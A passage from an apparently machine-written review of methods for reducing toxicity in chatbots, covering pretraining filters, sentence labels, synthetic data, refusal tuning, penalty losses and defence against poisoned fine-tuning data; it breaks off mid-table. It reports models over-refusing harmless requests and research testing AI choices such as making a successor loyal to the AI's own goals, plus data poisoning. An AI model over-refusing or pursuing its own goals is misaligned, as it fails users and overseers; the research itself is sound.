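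The source of those replies is unclear, since neither model had trained on replies that the classifier flagged. But the subject-changing model, unlike the other, had still read abusive messages as context. Dialogue models tend to copy their context, so once fine-tuning had taught this model to engage with every message, it may have started repeating the abuse. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

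Mixing some subject-changing examples into the polite fine-tuning data helped the model keep its good behaviour. The share of flagged replies fell to 6.1%, and to 0.2% when those examples had three times the weight. The model still conversed as well as the others.

Good behaviour learned in pretraining is therefore no more permanent than good behaviour learned in later safety training, since the fine-tuning loss rewards neither. The benefit of deleting unsafe examples lasted better, perhaps because a model needs no further training to avoid something it never learned. However, automatic classifiers both selected the training data and evaluated the replies, which probably makes all of these models look safer than they were.

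### Finding the harmful pages

A filter can remove only the harmful pages it detects. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web collections are toxic. They trained a classifier called HarmFormer to distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. Measured against labels from GPT-4o, HarmFormer caught 81% of toxic pages, and 88% of the pages it flagged were toxic. For hate and violence, the category closest to insults and prejudice, it caught only 44%, so a developer who relied on it would leave more than half of these pages in the training data. In this category, 59% of the pages it flagged were flagged correctly. Many of its mistakes involved news reports that quote hateful statements.

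Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model itself as the filter. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on unfiltered web text. Then they wrote a set of trigger phrases, short statements of the views they wanted to remove. One of them claimed that campaigners for social justice hate white people. They added each phrase to the end of an excerpt from the start of each document and had the model calculate how likely the phrase was at that point:

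$$\text{score}(d) = \max_{t \in T}\, \log p_\theta(t \mid d)$$

Here *d* is the document excerpt and *T* is the set of trigger phrases. A racist claim would be much more surprising at the end of a page about gardening than at the end of a page of white supremacist propaganda, so the gardening page gets a lower score. The researchers deleted every document that scored above a threshold. This removed 3.7% of the data, after a word list had already been used to filter out explicit pages and slurs.

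Eleven people checked samples of the documents and judged 9.43% of those in the top-scoring tenth harmful, compared with 0.66% of the rest. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the top tenth contains about 60% of all the harmful documents. However, about 90% of the documents in the top tenth are harmless, including the 5.86% that explain or oppose hateful views. These pages quote the views they criticise, so the trigger phrases fit them too.

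Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million weights. Those trained on the filtered data generated text with lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained on unfiltered or only word-screened text. A word-screened model also scored lower after another 30,000 training steps on the filtered data, so starting from scratch wasn't essential. The filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on two standard tests of word prediction. This may be partly because the tests contain offensive text, since 2.3% of the examples in one of them include a word from the list.

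The method is limited because it assesses a long page only by its opening, and because its trigger phrases worked less well for sexism and homophobia than for politics. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a government could use the same technique to remove its opponents' views from training data.

### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

Deleting harmful text also deletes whatever else a model could have learned from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the harmful text but labelled it. They split each training document into sentences, scored each sentence with the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and inserted a token meaning "good" or "bad" before each one. They then trained the model on the labelled text in the usual way, so it learned what tends to follow each label. To generate text, they prompted the model with the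 "good" label.

CTRL had used one source label per document, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling every sentence worked substantially better.

The experiments tested the method on models with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for pretraining with labels, about 13 times lower. The labelled model matched the ordinary one on most tests of ability. Deleting toxic documents also worked well, ranking first or second for safety on each of the three problems studied.

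To compare this with fine-tuning, the researchers took the ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its training and used labels only for the rest. Both versions were clearly more toxic than the model that had labels throughout. The pattern was the same when the aim was to avoid leaking personal information, with scores (lower is better) of 0.0013 for labels throughout, 0.0018 for labels in the last half, and 0.0023 for labels in the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is a lot of fine-tuning, since the typical examples the paper cites used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

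These results have the same weakness as Xu and colleagues' experiment, because Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output. The model trained on the labelled text was also vulnerable to attack. Another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke it and learned from the most successful ones. After ten rounds, the attacked model's replies were up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's, but their toxicity score was still rising.

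In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights using both labels and several kinds of new text. They gave web pages a safety score from 0 (safest) to 5. Another model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the sensitive material carefully. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then essays on why such requests are wrong.

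The researchers also inserted a warning token at random points in unsafe text, so that the token made up 5% of the text's length. During decoding, the program checks how likely the warning token would be after each candidate continuation. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning, then chooses among the rest as usual.

After pretraining, every model went through the same kind of safety training and then answered almost no harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless school math problems and tested them again.

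| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral essays as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens as well | 8.4% |

This test is useful because it measures what remains after later training weakens the suppression. The models looked equally safe before the mathematics training, and the effects of their different pretraining showed only afterwards.

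Maini and colleagues also compared adding warning tokens in pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, the model pretrained with the tokens answered about 8% of harmful requests, and the other answered about 30%. The tokens may not account for the whole gap. The second model had "standard pretraining", so it probably also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and essays, which alone brought the rate down to 20.0%. All of these figures measure compliance with harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would insult someone.

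### Adding examples of good conduct

Tice and colleagues asked a narrower question: does a model's behaviour depend on what its training text says about AI systems? They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The versions differed only in their material about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
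- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that matched a list of terms about AI or hostile machines, which removed about 9% of the web documents.
- **Bad conduct added:** unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- **Good conduct added:** unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

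The synthetic documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect extended to situations the model had not read about.

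| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model and the one trained with added examples of bad conduct both scored close to 50%, the score expected from choosing at random, so neither strongly preferred bad behaviour. Removing text about AI made the model choose the good option more often, and adding examples of good conduct had a much larger effect. The results on the held-back scenarios are more convincing than the others, because the model couldn't have learned those answers from matching documents.

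After the same later training and with a helpful-assistant prompt, the unfiltered model was still at 34% and the model with examples of good conduct was at 9%, so the later training had not improved the second model. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the later safety data dealt mostly with toxicity and misuse, while their scenarios involve deception and power-seeking.

The same explanation limits what we can conclude from the experiment about inherited outputs. The experiment measures which of two described actions a model selects, and a model could choose the honest action in every scenario and still be unpleasant to talk to. It is an open question whether pretraining on stories about courteous chatbots would make a model courteous.

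The models' average score on seven standard tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points, with larger drops on some tests. Each version had only one training run, so part of the drop may be due to chance. The added documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

If less toxic text makes a less toxic model, the best pretraining data should contain none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this is wrong once later training is taken into account. Their reasoning starts from the overlapping directions that represent features inside a network. They measure the overlap of feature *i* by its closest neighbour:

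$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j \right|$$

Each **v** is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 for a feature that is perpendicular to all others and 1 for one that shares another's direction. In a tiny transformer, features that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity is a rare feature in very clean data, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb other features. More toxic text should give toxicity a direction of its own, which a developer can suppress with less damage.

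To test this, Li and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 and added text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives average Perspective scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and on RealToxicityPrompts.

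| Later treatment | C4 only (ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts) | With 10% 4chan (ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

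The 4chan text made the untreated model considerably more toxic, but after every treatment, the model trained on it was less toxic than the one trained without it. This benefit peaked at around 10% to 15% 4chan text and then shrank.

The benefit was large with DPO but only about two points with fine-tuning on example replies, the method closest to polite dialogue fine-tuning. The comparison of strong steering is also less fair than it looks, because steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

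Other experiments give the argument some support. Maini and colleagues' model trained on only the safest pages answered more harmful requests than the one trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that it had never learned to deal with unsafe material, though its narrower range of subjects could also have contributed. Tice and colleagues added stories of bad conduct to one model's pretraining data, and after later training it did better than the unfiltered model. They cite Li and colleagues' account as a possible reason. Their documents about good conduct also often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so the successful model trained on those documents had been exposed to bad ideas too.

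Other evidence, however, suggests that a model may not need to know a subject well to learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Toxicity may be different, because it is partly a manner of speaking that can appear in any conversation, while medicine is a body of knowledge.

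Harmless fine-tuning can return a model towards its pretrained behaviour. For Li and colleagues' model, that behaviour is worse, with a score of 46.1 instead of 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. They did not fine-tune their treated models again to see whether the advantage lasted. Keeping toxic text therefore makes most sense for a developer who will apply strong preference training or steering and control the model afterwards. It is riskier for weights that others will download and fine-tune on a few thousand conversations.

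### Working with single tokens

Deleting a whole page because of one harmful sentence wastes the rest. *IF-GUIDE* describes how to find the individual tokens that make a model toxic. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted slightly more. The researchers score each token in the training data by how much it raises the probability of known toxic continuations, minus how much it raises the probability of harmless ones. They select the highest-scoring tokens and their neighbours, up to 2% of the total.

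Deleting influential text worked poorly. When the researchers ranked whole documents by a standard influence score and removed the top 10%, toxicity fell by at most a tenth. So instead of deleting the selected tokens, they trained the model against them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The first sum is the ordinary pretraining loss for every token outside the selected set *T*. The second has the opposite sign, so training makes the selected tokens less likely in their contexts. The constant *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

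The table shows results for Pythia-1B, which the researchers trained from scratch on a billion tokens. It gives the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which Detoxify classified at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 33.5% | 18.7 |
| Word list on training data | 63.7% | 26.0% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity classifier on training data | 51.3% | 20.1% | 18.6 |
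| DPO after pretraining | 69.2% | 17.4% | 19.1 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 10.1% | 2.9% | 22.2 |

The penalty was far more effective than DPO or either filter, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff when they penalised toxic sentences directly. The resulting model resisted provocation better than their other models but did very badly on a test of reading ability.

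The researchers' model could evidently still write toxic text but had learned to suppress it. They found a direction in its last layer that separated toxic from non-toxic openings, and when they pushed the model backwards along it, the model wrote toxic text for every opening. This suggests they were wrong to conclude that the model avoids toxic concepts entirely. They based that conclusion on another test, in which no layer gave toxic words an average probability above 0.4%.

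Rathi and Radford also filter single tokens, but select them with a classifier. The model either reads the unwanted tokens as context without training to predict them, or sees a neutral placeholder instead. For the same loss of related knowledge, filtering tokens removed more knowledge of the unwanted subject than deleting documents did. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were deleted, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown the same for insults.

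### Who can afford it

Most of these methods require pretraining a model, which few organisations do. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs would take about 20,000 hours, or more than two years, on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, and the resulting model is small by commercial standards. Li and colleagues' billion-weight models needed at most 192 hours each, but they are too weak to be useful chatbots.

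Labelling the data takes less compute than training on it. Ngo and colleagues found that models with 355 million weights or fewer could not score documents reliably, so they had to use the 1.5-billion-weight model. *IF-GUIDE* needed 145 hours on an H100 to score a billion tokens with a billion-weight model. With a 160-million-weight model and some shortcuts, it needed 7.5 hours and worked about as well. At that rate, scoring Tice and colleagues' 500 billion tokens would take about 3,750 hours. This would add substantially to the compute needed for a run, but later models could reuse the scores.

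A team that only downloads a model's weights can't change its original pretraining data, but it can train the model on more documents before fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained their finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about good conduct. After the usual later training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. (Both rates are higher than the 9% above, probably because the prompt was different.) A billion tokens is about 0.2% of the original training, so the extra training might take about 40 hours on one H100. The researchers have also published their synthetic documents.

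For toxicity, the most relevant result is from *IF-GUIDE*, which trained a downloaded, pretrained Pythia-2.8B on about 400 million more tokens and penalized the toxic ones. This reduced toxicity substantially, using 0.13% of the original training compute. Across the models treated this way, the reduction was comparable to applying the penalty from the start, and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%. These results are more encouraging for late intervention than those of Korbak and colleagues, perhaps because the penalty acts directly on toxic tokens and doesn't depend on a label.

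Both of these late interventions started from purely pretrained models. A team that trains a downloaded instruction-tuned model on hundreds of millions of web tokens would risk losing the model's safety training, and might have to repeat the instruction tuning. Even a purely pretrained model still has to go through the polite fine-tuning afterwards, which is when Xu and colleagues' subject-changing model went from 0.05% to 13.2%. The team would therefore need to test the model again after fine-tuning, and probably include some examples of the new behaviour in the polite conversations.

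## Changing the fine-tuning examples and the training objective

A team that downloads a pretrained model usually controls only the fine-tuning stage. It can add examples of good answers to hostile messages, or change the training objective to penalise bad replies directly. Deleting bad fine-tuning examples, by contrast, does not teach the model how to answer abuse.

### Replacing bad replies with a change of subject

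Xu and colleagues applied their version of the first approach, which they call "baked-in" safety, to BST 2.7B. Whenever a safety classifier flagged a reply or the message just before it, they replaced the reply with an invitation to discuss one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. They also used this change of subject in pretraining smaller models. They then trained BST 2.7B with the usual loss. The finished model needs no separate classifier, so anyone who downloads it gets the safer behaviour.

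A "safety weight" controls how often training draws from the changed examples rather than the unchanged ones. The table shows its effect in Reddit contexts. The last column is based on the assumption that the classifier never flagged an invitation to change the subject.

| Safety weight | Flagged replies | Changes of subject | Flagged share of the other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B, no safety examples | 10.0% | none | 10.0% |
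| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 2.7% |

Xu and colleagues chose the model with a weight of 1.5 for further tests. It had the fewest flagged replies, but it avoided the subject in two-thirds of the Reddit contexts. A model that had learned the training rule perfectly would probably have done so only about 30% of the time, because a similar rule removed 30% of the examples when the researchers filtered their Reddit pretraining data. The model with a weight of 0.5 changed the subject at close to that rate, and 3.3% of its replies were flagged. The falling numbers in the last column don't prove that the model's replies became safer when it stayed on the subject, because it may have avoided the contexts where it was most likely to say something offensive.

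The model was evasive mostly in Reddit contexts. It changed the subject only 0.2% of the time in the polite ConvAI2 contexts, and never in ordinary conversations with people. When judges compared those conversations with BST 2.7B's, 46% preferred the safer model and 54% the original, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 40% of judges preferred another version that replied to flagged messages with a bland apology, which, unlike a new topic, gives the user nothing to talk about.

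In the adversarial test, people judged 75.6% of the baked-in model's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% for BST 2.7B. The odds of an unacceptable reply fell by a factor of about 2.5, while the odds of a flagged reply in Reddit contexts fell by a factor of 12. The benefit therefore shrank in harder contexts, whereas the benefit of polite fine-tuning had disappeared. Part of the difference between the two factors may again come from the switch to human judges.

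Adding the same examples to the training data from the start of pretraining did not help further. The model changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit contexts, but people accepted only 68.3% of its replies in the adversarial test. It evidently did not evade all the provocations that people had invented.

### Better answers to abuse

Changing the subject is safe, but it ignores what the user has said. The bot doesn't disagree with someone who expresses prejudice, and it asks someone in distress about an unrelated topic such as paddleboarding. Xu and colleagues review several studies of how a bot should respond to abuse, which disagree on the best strategy. In one, people enjoyed a bot more when it answered insults with an apology and some emotion than when it avoided the insult or attacked the user in return. In another, people's preferred response depended on the type of sexual harassment. In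 a third, users were less likely to offend again when the bot avoided the subject and asked for their name than when it showed empathy or confronted them. The studies implemented these strategies differently, so their results are hard to compare.

Later datasets contain more varied answers, including kinds that polite small talk lacks. SaFeRDialogues, part of BlenderBot 3's fine-tuning data, shows how to respond gracefully when someone points out that a message was offensive. In ProsocialDialog's conversations, one speaker says something objectionable and the other responds by appealing to social norms.

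### Further training on non-toxic text

Collecting harmless web text takes less effort than writing good answers to abuse. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents from a collection of about 150,000, then repeated their test, in which the model generates 25 continuations of each opening. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Opening | GPT-2 | After further training |
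|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 23% |
| Toxic | 88% | 59% |

Assuming that all continuations of the same kind of opening were equally likely to be toxic, the risk of toxicity per continuation fell by a factor of about 4.2 with no opening, 2.5 with non-toxic openings and 2.3 with toxic ones. The extra training thus changed what GPT-2 wrote without an opening more than what it wrote in response to one. Gehman and colleagues ask whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data, and these results provide no evidence that GPT-2 did.

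Further training was still one of the most effective methods in their comparison. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports a similar ranking in a later comparison on difficult openings. GPT-2's probability of producing toxic text started near 40%, and further training on non-toxic text reduced it by 27%, more than the other methods.

Gehman and colleagues also labelled each document as toxic or non-toxic, trained GPT-2 further on the labelled text, and then put the non-toxic label before each opening. For non-toxic openings, the chance of a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 44%. Labels worked much better for Korbak and colleagues, who used them throughout pretraining.

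Xu and colleagues had mixed results with labels in fine-tuning. Labelling replies as safe or unsafe and asking BST 2.7B for safe ones reduced the share of flagged replies in Reddit contexts only from 10.0% to 8.0%. Labelling replies by whether they contained gendered words, and asking for replies without them, reduced it to 5.3%. Avoiding gendered words may steer the model away from some sexist remarks. However, the model trained with gender labels gave acceptable replies in only 55.6% of the adversarial conversations, almost exactly the same share as the original BST 2.7B.

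### Eighty carefully written answers

A small dataset can have a large effect if its answers address the right subjects. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 80 question-answer pairs.

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) summarizes work on a fine-tuning dataset of 80 questions and answers. The researchers chose eight sensitive topics, such as abuse, health and discrimination, and wrote down how the model should treat each one. On human appearance, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and the other ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers,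 which were 40 to 340 words long. The dataset was 120 kilobytes, and GPT-3's training data was nearly five million times as large.

Most of the models received only 40 weight updates, over two passes through the data in batches of four. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia.

They tested every model on 40 questions about the sensitive topics and collected three answers to each. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The table gives average ratings for the largest model on six of the topics.

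| Topic | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism and white supremacy | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The benefit grew with model size. The largest model's answers were the most toxic on average before fine-tuning and the least toxic after it. The control models scored between the originals and the models trained on the 80 answers, so good writing helped a little, but the positions expressed in the answers mattered more. On most tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

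Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had generalized beyond the 80 answers they were fine-tuned on. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that fine-tuning drew on similar text in GPT-3's pretraining data that already expressed the desired views. On this explanation, models inherit considerate answers from pretraining just as they inherit hostile ones, and a few examples can make the considerate answers more likely. This would also explain why larger models improved more, since they had probably learned more from that text.

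Individual answers still varied in quality. In one test question, a pupil described abuse by a teacher. GPT-3 answered that pupils should not question their teachers. The fine-tuned model recognised the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the pupil to be grateful for having a choice.

A separate test identified the word each model associated most strongly with each social group. In two of the smaller fine-tuned models, the top word for Muslims was "Isil" or "terrorism", although neither word had ranked first in those models before fine-tuning. A single word per group is weak evidence, but it suggests that a better average rating may not mean less prejudice against every group.

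The main limitation for dialogue is that every rated answer was a response to a single question, in the same format as the training data. The results don't show how these models would behave after ten turns with a hostile user.

### Adding refusals, and adding too many

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how many safety examples a larger fine-tuning set needs. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA and one of Falcon, all purely pretrained, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They mixed in between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and the researchers reviewed them.

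LLaMA 7B fine-tuned without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked. Adding 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training set) made them much less harmful. The models trained with safety examples did no worse on general tests. In one comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge model rated LLaMA's answers better 30% of the time without safety examples and 34% of the time with 500.

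The safety examples also made the model overcautious. After training on 2,000 of them, it responded to more than half of 50 harmless test requests as if they were dangerous. These requests contained alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model seems to have learned to respond partly to the wording of a request rather than its meaning, and word lists delete harmless text for the same reason. The training data did little to prevent this, because it had many refusals of requests about killing and few friendly answers about killing weeds.

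The wording of the safety examples also affected how well they transferred. Bianchi and colleagues trained most of their models on examples worded as instructions, such as a request to write a guide to burglary. A model trained instead on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions or on a mixture of both.

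Similarly, models fine-tuned without safety examples usually rejected a prejudiced claim when asked whether they agreed with it, but would write an argument for it when told to. A developer who tests only the model's stated opinions would miss the second behavior.

Bianchi and colleagues measured harm partly with a classifier trained on conversations from the same collection as their safety examples, although a separate moderation service from OpenAI showed the same trend. They did not try to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and they expect that skilled attackers could.

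### Penalising bad replies

All the methods so far use the ordinary loss, which makes bad replies rarer only as a side effect. Other methods train the model to give specific bad replies less often. DPO does this with pairs of good and bad replies to the same context, but simpler methods need only the bad reply.

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced to stop models from repeating themselves, adds this penalty for each token *y*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> of a bad reply:

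$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-)\right)$$

The penalty is about 0.01 if the model gives the token a probability of 1%, and about 2.3 if the probability is 90%, so training pushes hardest against the tokens the model is most likely to produce. The model still trains on good replies with the ordinary loss, and a constant sets the penalty's weight.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, propose comparing the bad token with a specific alternative. The CRINGE loss uses the scores that the model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. It takes the score *s*<sup>−</sup> of the bad token and the score *s*<sup>+</sup> of another token:

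$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\right)$$

The data do not include a good alternative to the bad token, so the method picks one at random from the model's most likely tokens, favouring the more probable ones. The loss is small when this alternative scores much higher than the bad token.

An invented example shows how the two losses differ. A model has written "You are so" and can continue with "stupid", "dull" or "kind". Only "stupid" is marked as bad in the training data. The table gives the probabilities after one training step of size 1, applied directly to the words' scores.

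| | "stupid" | "dull" | "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Unlikelihood | 27% | 28% | 45% |
| CRINGE, with "kind" as the alternative | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| CRINGE, with "dull" as the alternative | 21% | 44% | 35% |

Unlikelihood training lowers the score of "stupid" and raises the scores of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so the score of another insult rises along with that of the compliment. CRINGE lowers the score of "stupid" more and raises only the score of the alternative it picks. This works well when it picks "kind", as it would 60% of the time here. If it picks "dull", the total probability of an insult rises slightly, from 64% to 65%.

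Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model is good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. This assumption is weakest for a model with strong hostile tendencies from pretraining, which may replace one insult with another, although further rounds of training can penalise the new insult too. Both losses apply to every token of a bad reply, including harmless words such as "you" and "are".

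### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The CRINGE method can use several rounds of training. After the first round, the model replies to the contexts in the training data, and a classifier labels its replies as good or bad. The next round adds these labelled replies to the training set. This process can find and penalise insults that the model learned in pretraining and that appear nowhere in the original fine-tuning data.

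Adolphs and colleagues tested the losses on a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot trained on Reddit. They fine-tuned it on good and bad examples from three safety datasets, including the adversarial conversations that Xu and colleagues collected. The models then replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a classifier judged the replies. To check ordinary conversation, the researchers scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the models' replies matched human replies in ConvAI2.

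| Training | Safe replies to toxic comments | Match with human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The 99.9% is less convincing than it looks because the classifier that judged the final replies had also labelled the model's replies during training, so the model was in effect trained to pass that test. The one-round result does not have this problem. Adolphs and colleagues also scored the replies with Perspective API, and CRINGE still did well compared with the other methods. Their comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the good examples alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from penalising bad ones.

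Some of the safe replies are also evasive. After one obscene comment, the repeated CRINGE model expressed sympathy, then asked whether the user had pets and said it had a cat. It had apparently learned much the same evasion as models trained with baked-in safety. Comparing its replies with human ones could not reveal this, because the comparison used polite conversations, in which the model had no reason to be evasive.

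### Steering between a safe model and a toxic one

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, use two additional models as guides. They fine-tune one on safe conversations and the other on toxic ones, then freeze both. Their method, LOT, trains a third model to resemble the safe guide and differ from the toxic one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LOT}} = \xi\,\mathcal{L} \;-\; \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{toxic}}) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

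The first term is the ordinary loss, which keeps the replies fluent and relevant. The constants *ξ*, *γ* and *λ* set the importance of each term. The Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*<sub>JS</sub> measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

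It is zero when *p* and *q* are identical and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. This limit is useful because if LOT used the ordinary KL divergence, training could keep lowering the loss without end by moving further from the toxic guide, to the detriment of everything else.

If the two guides give the same probabilities at a given token, and *γ* equals *λ*, the last two terms cancel out and training treats that token normally. LOT can therefore avoid penalising the harmless words in a toxic reply, which unlikelihood training and CRINGE penalise along with the rest. But the terms would also cancel in a hostile context where neither guide had learned anything distinctive, so the model would learn nothing about safety from it.

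Khalatbari and colleagues report that toxicity was up to four times lower with LOT than in the models they compared it with, and that rates of engaging and fluent replies were four to six times higher. Fluency gains that large suggest that some of the other models did badly, so the gains may be only partly due to LOT. The method needs the two guides only during training, so the finished model is as fast as an ordinary one.

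### Repairing a poisoned dataset

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) combines replacement replies with preference training to protect a chatbot from toxic examples in its fine-tuning data, whether someone planted them or the developer collected them by accident. An earlier version of the system was called TuneShield. The paper explicitly excludes toxicity inherited from the original model from its goals, but its experiments still provide some of the best recent evidence about inherited toxicity.

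Optimus first looks for toxic examples in the fine-tuning data. It can use any toxicity classifier, but its own method prompts Llama 2 Chat with each conversation and the question of whether it would be safe to continue. If "no" is the more likely answer, Optimus treats the example as toxic. It then replaces the toxic reply with either a fixed apology or an empathetic reply that another safety-trained model generates for that context. After fine-tuning the chatbot on the repaired data, Optimus applies DPO, with the replacement as the preferred reply and the toxic original as the rejected one.

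The researchers tested this on polite conversations mixed with two kinds of toxic examples. The offensive set (30% of the training data) contained insults, threats and hate speech. The other set (10%) contained replies that are harmful mainly in context. These replies agree with a toxic message, express a biased opinion, or overlook signs that the user is at risk. For the empathetic replacements, the table gives the share of 1,000 toxic contexts that led a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B Chat to give a toxic reply.

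| Fine-tuning | Offensive examples | Examples harmful in context |
|---|---|---|
| Polite conversations only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Suspect examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
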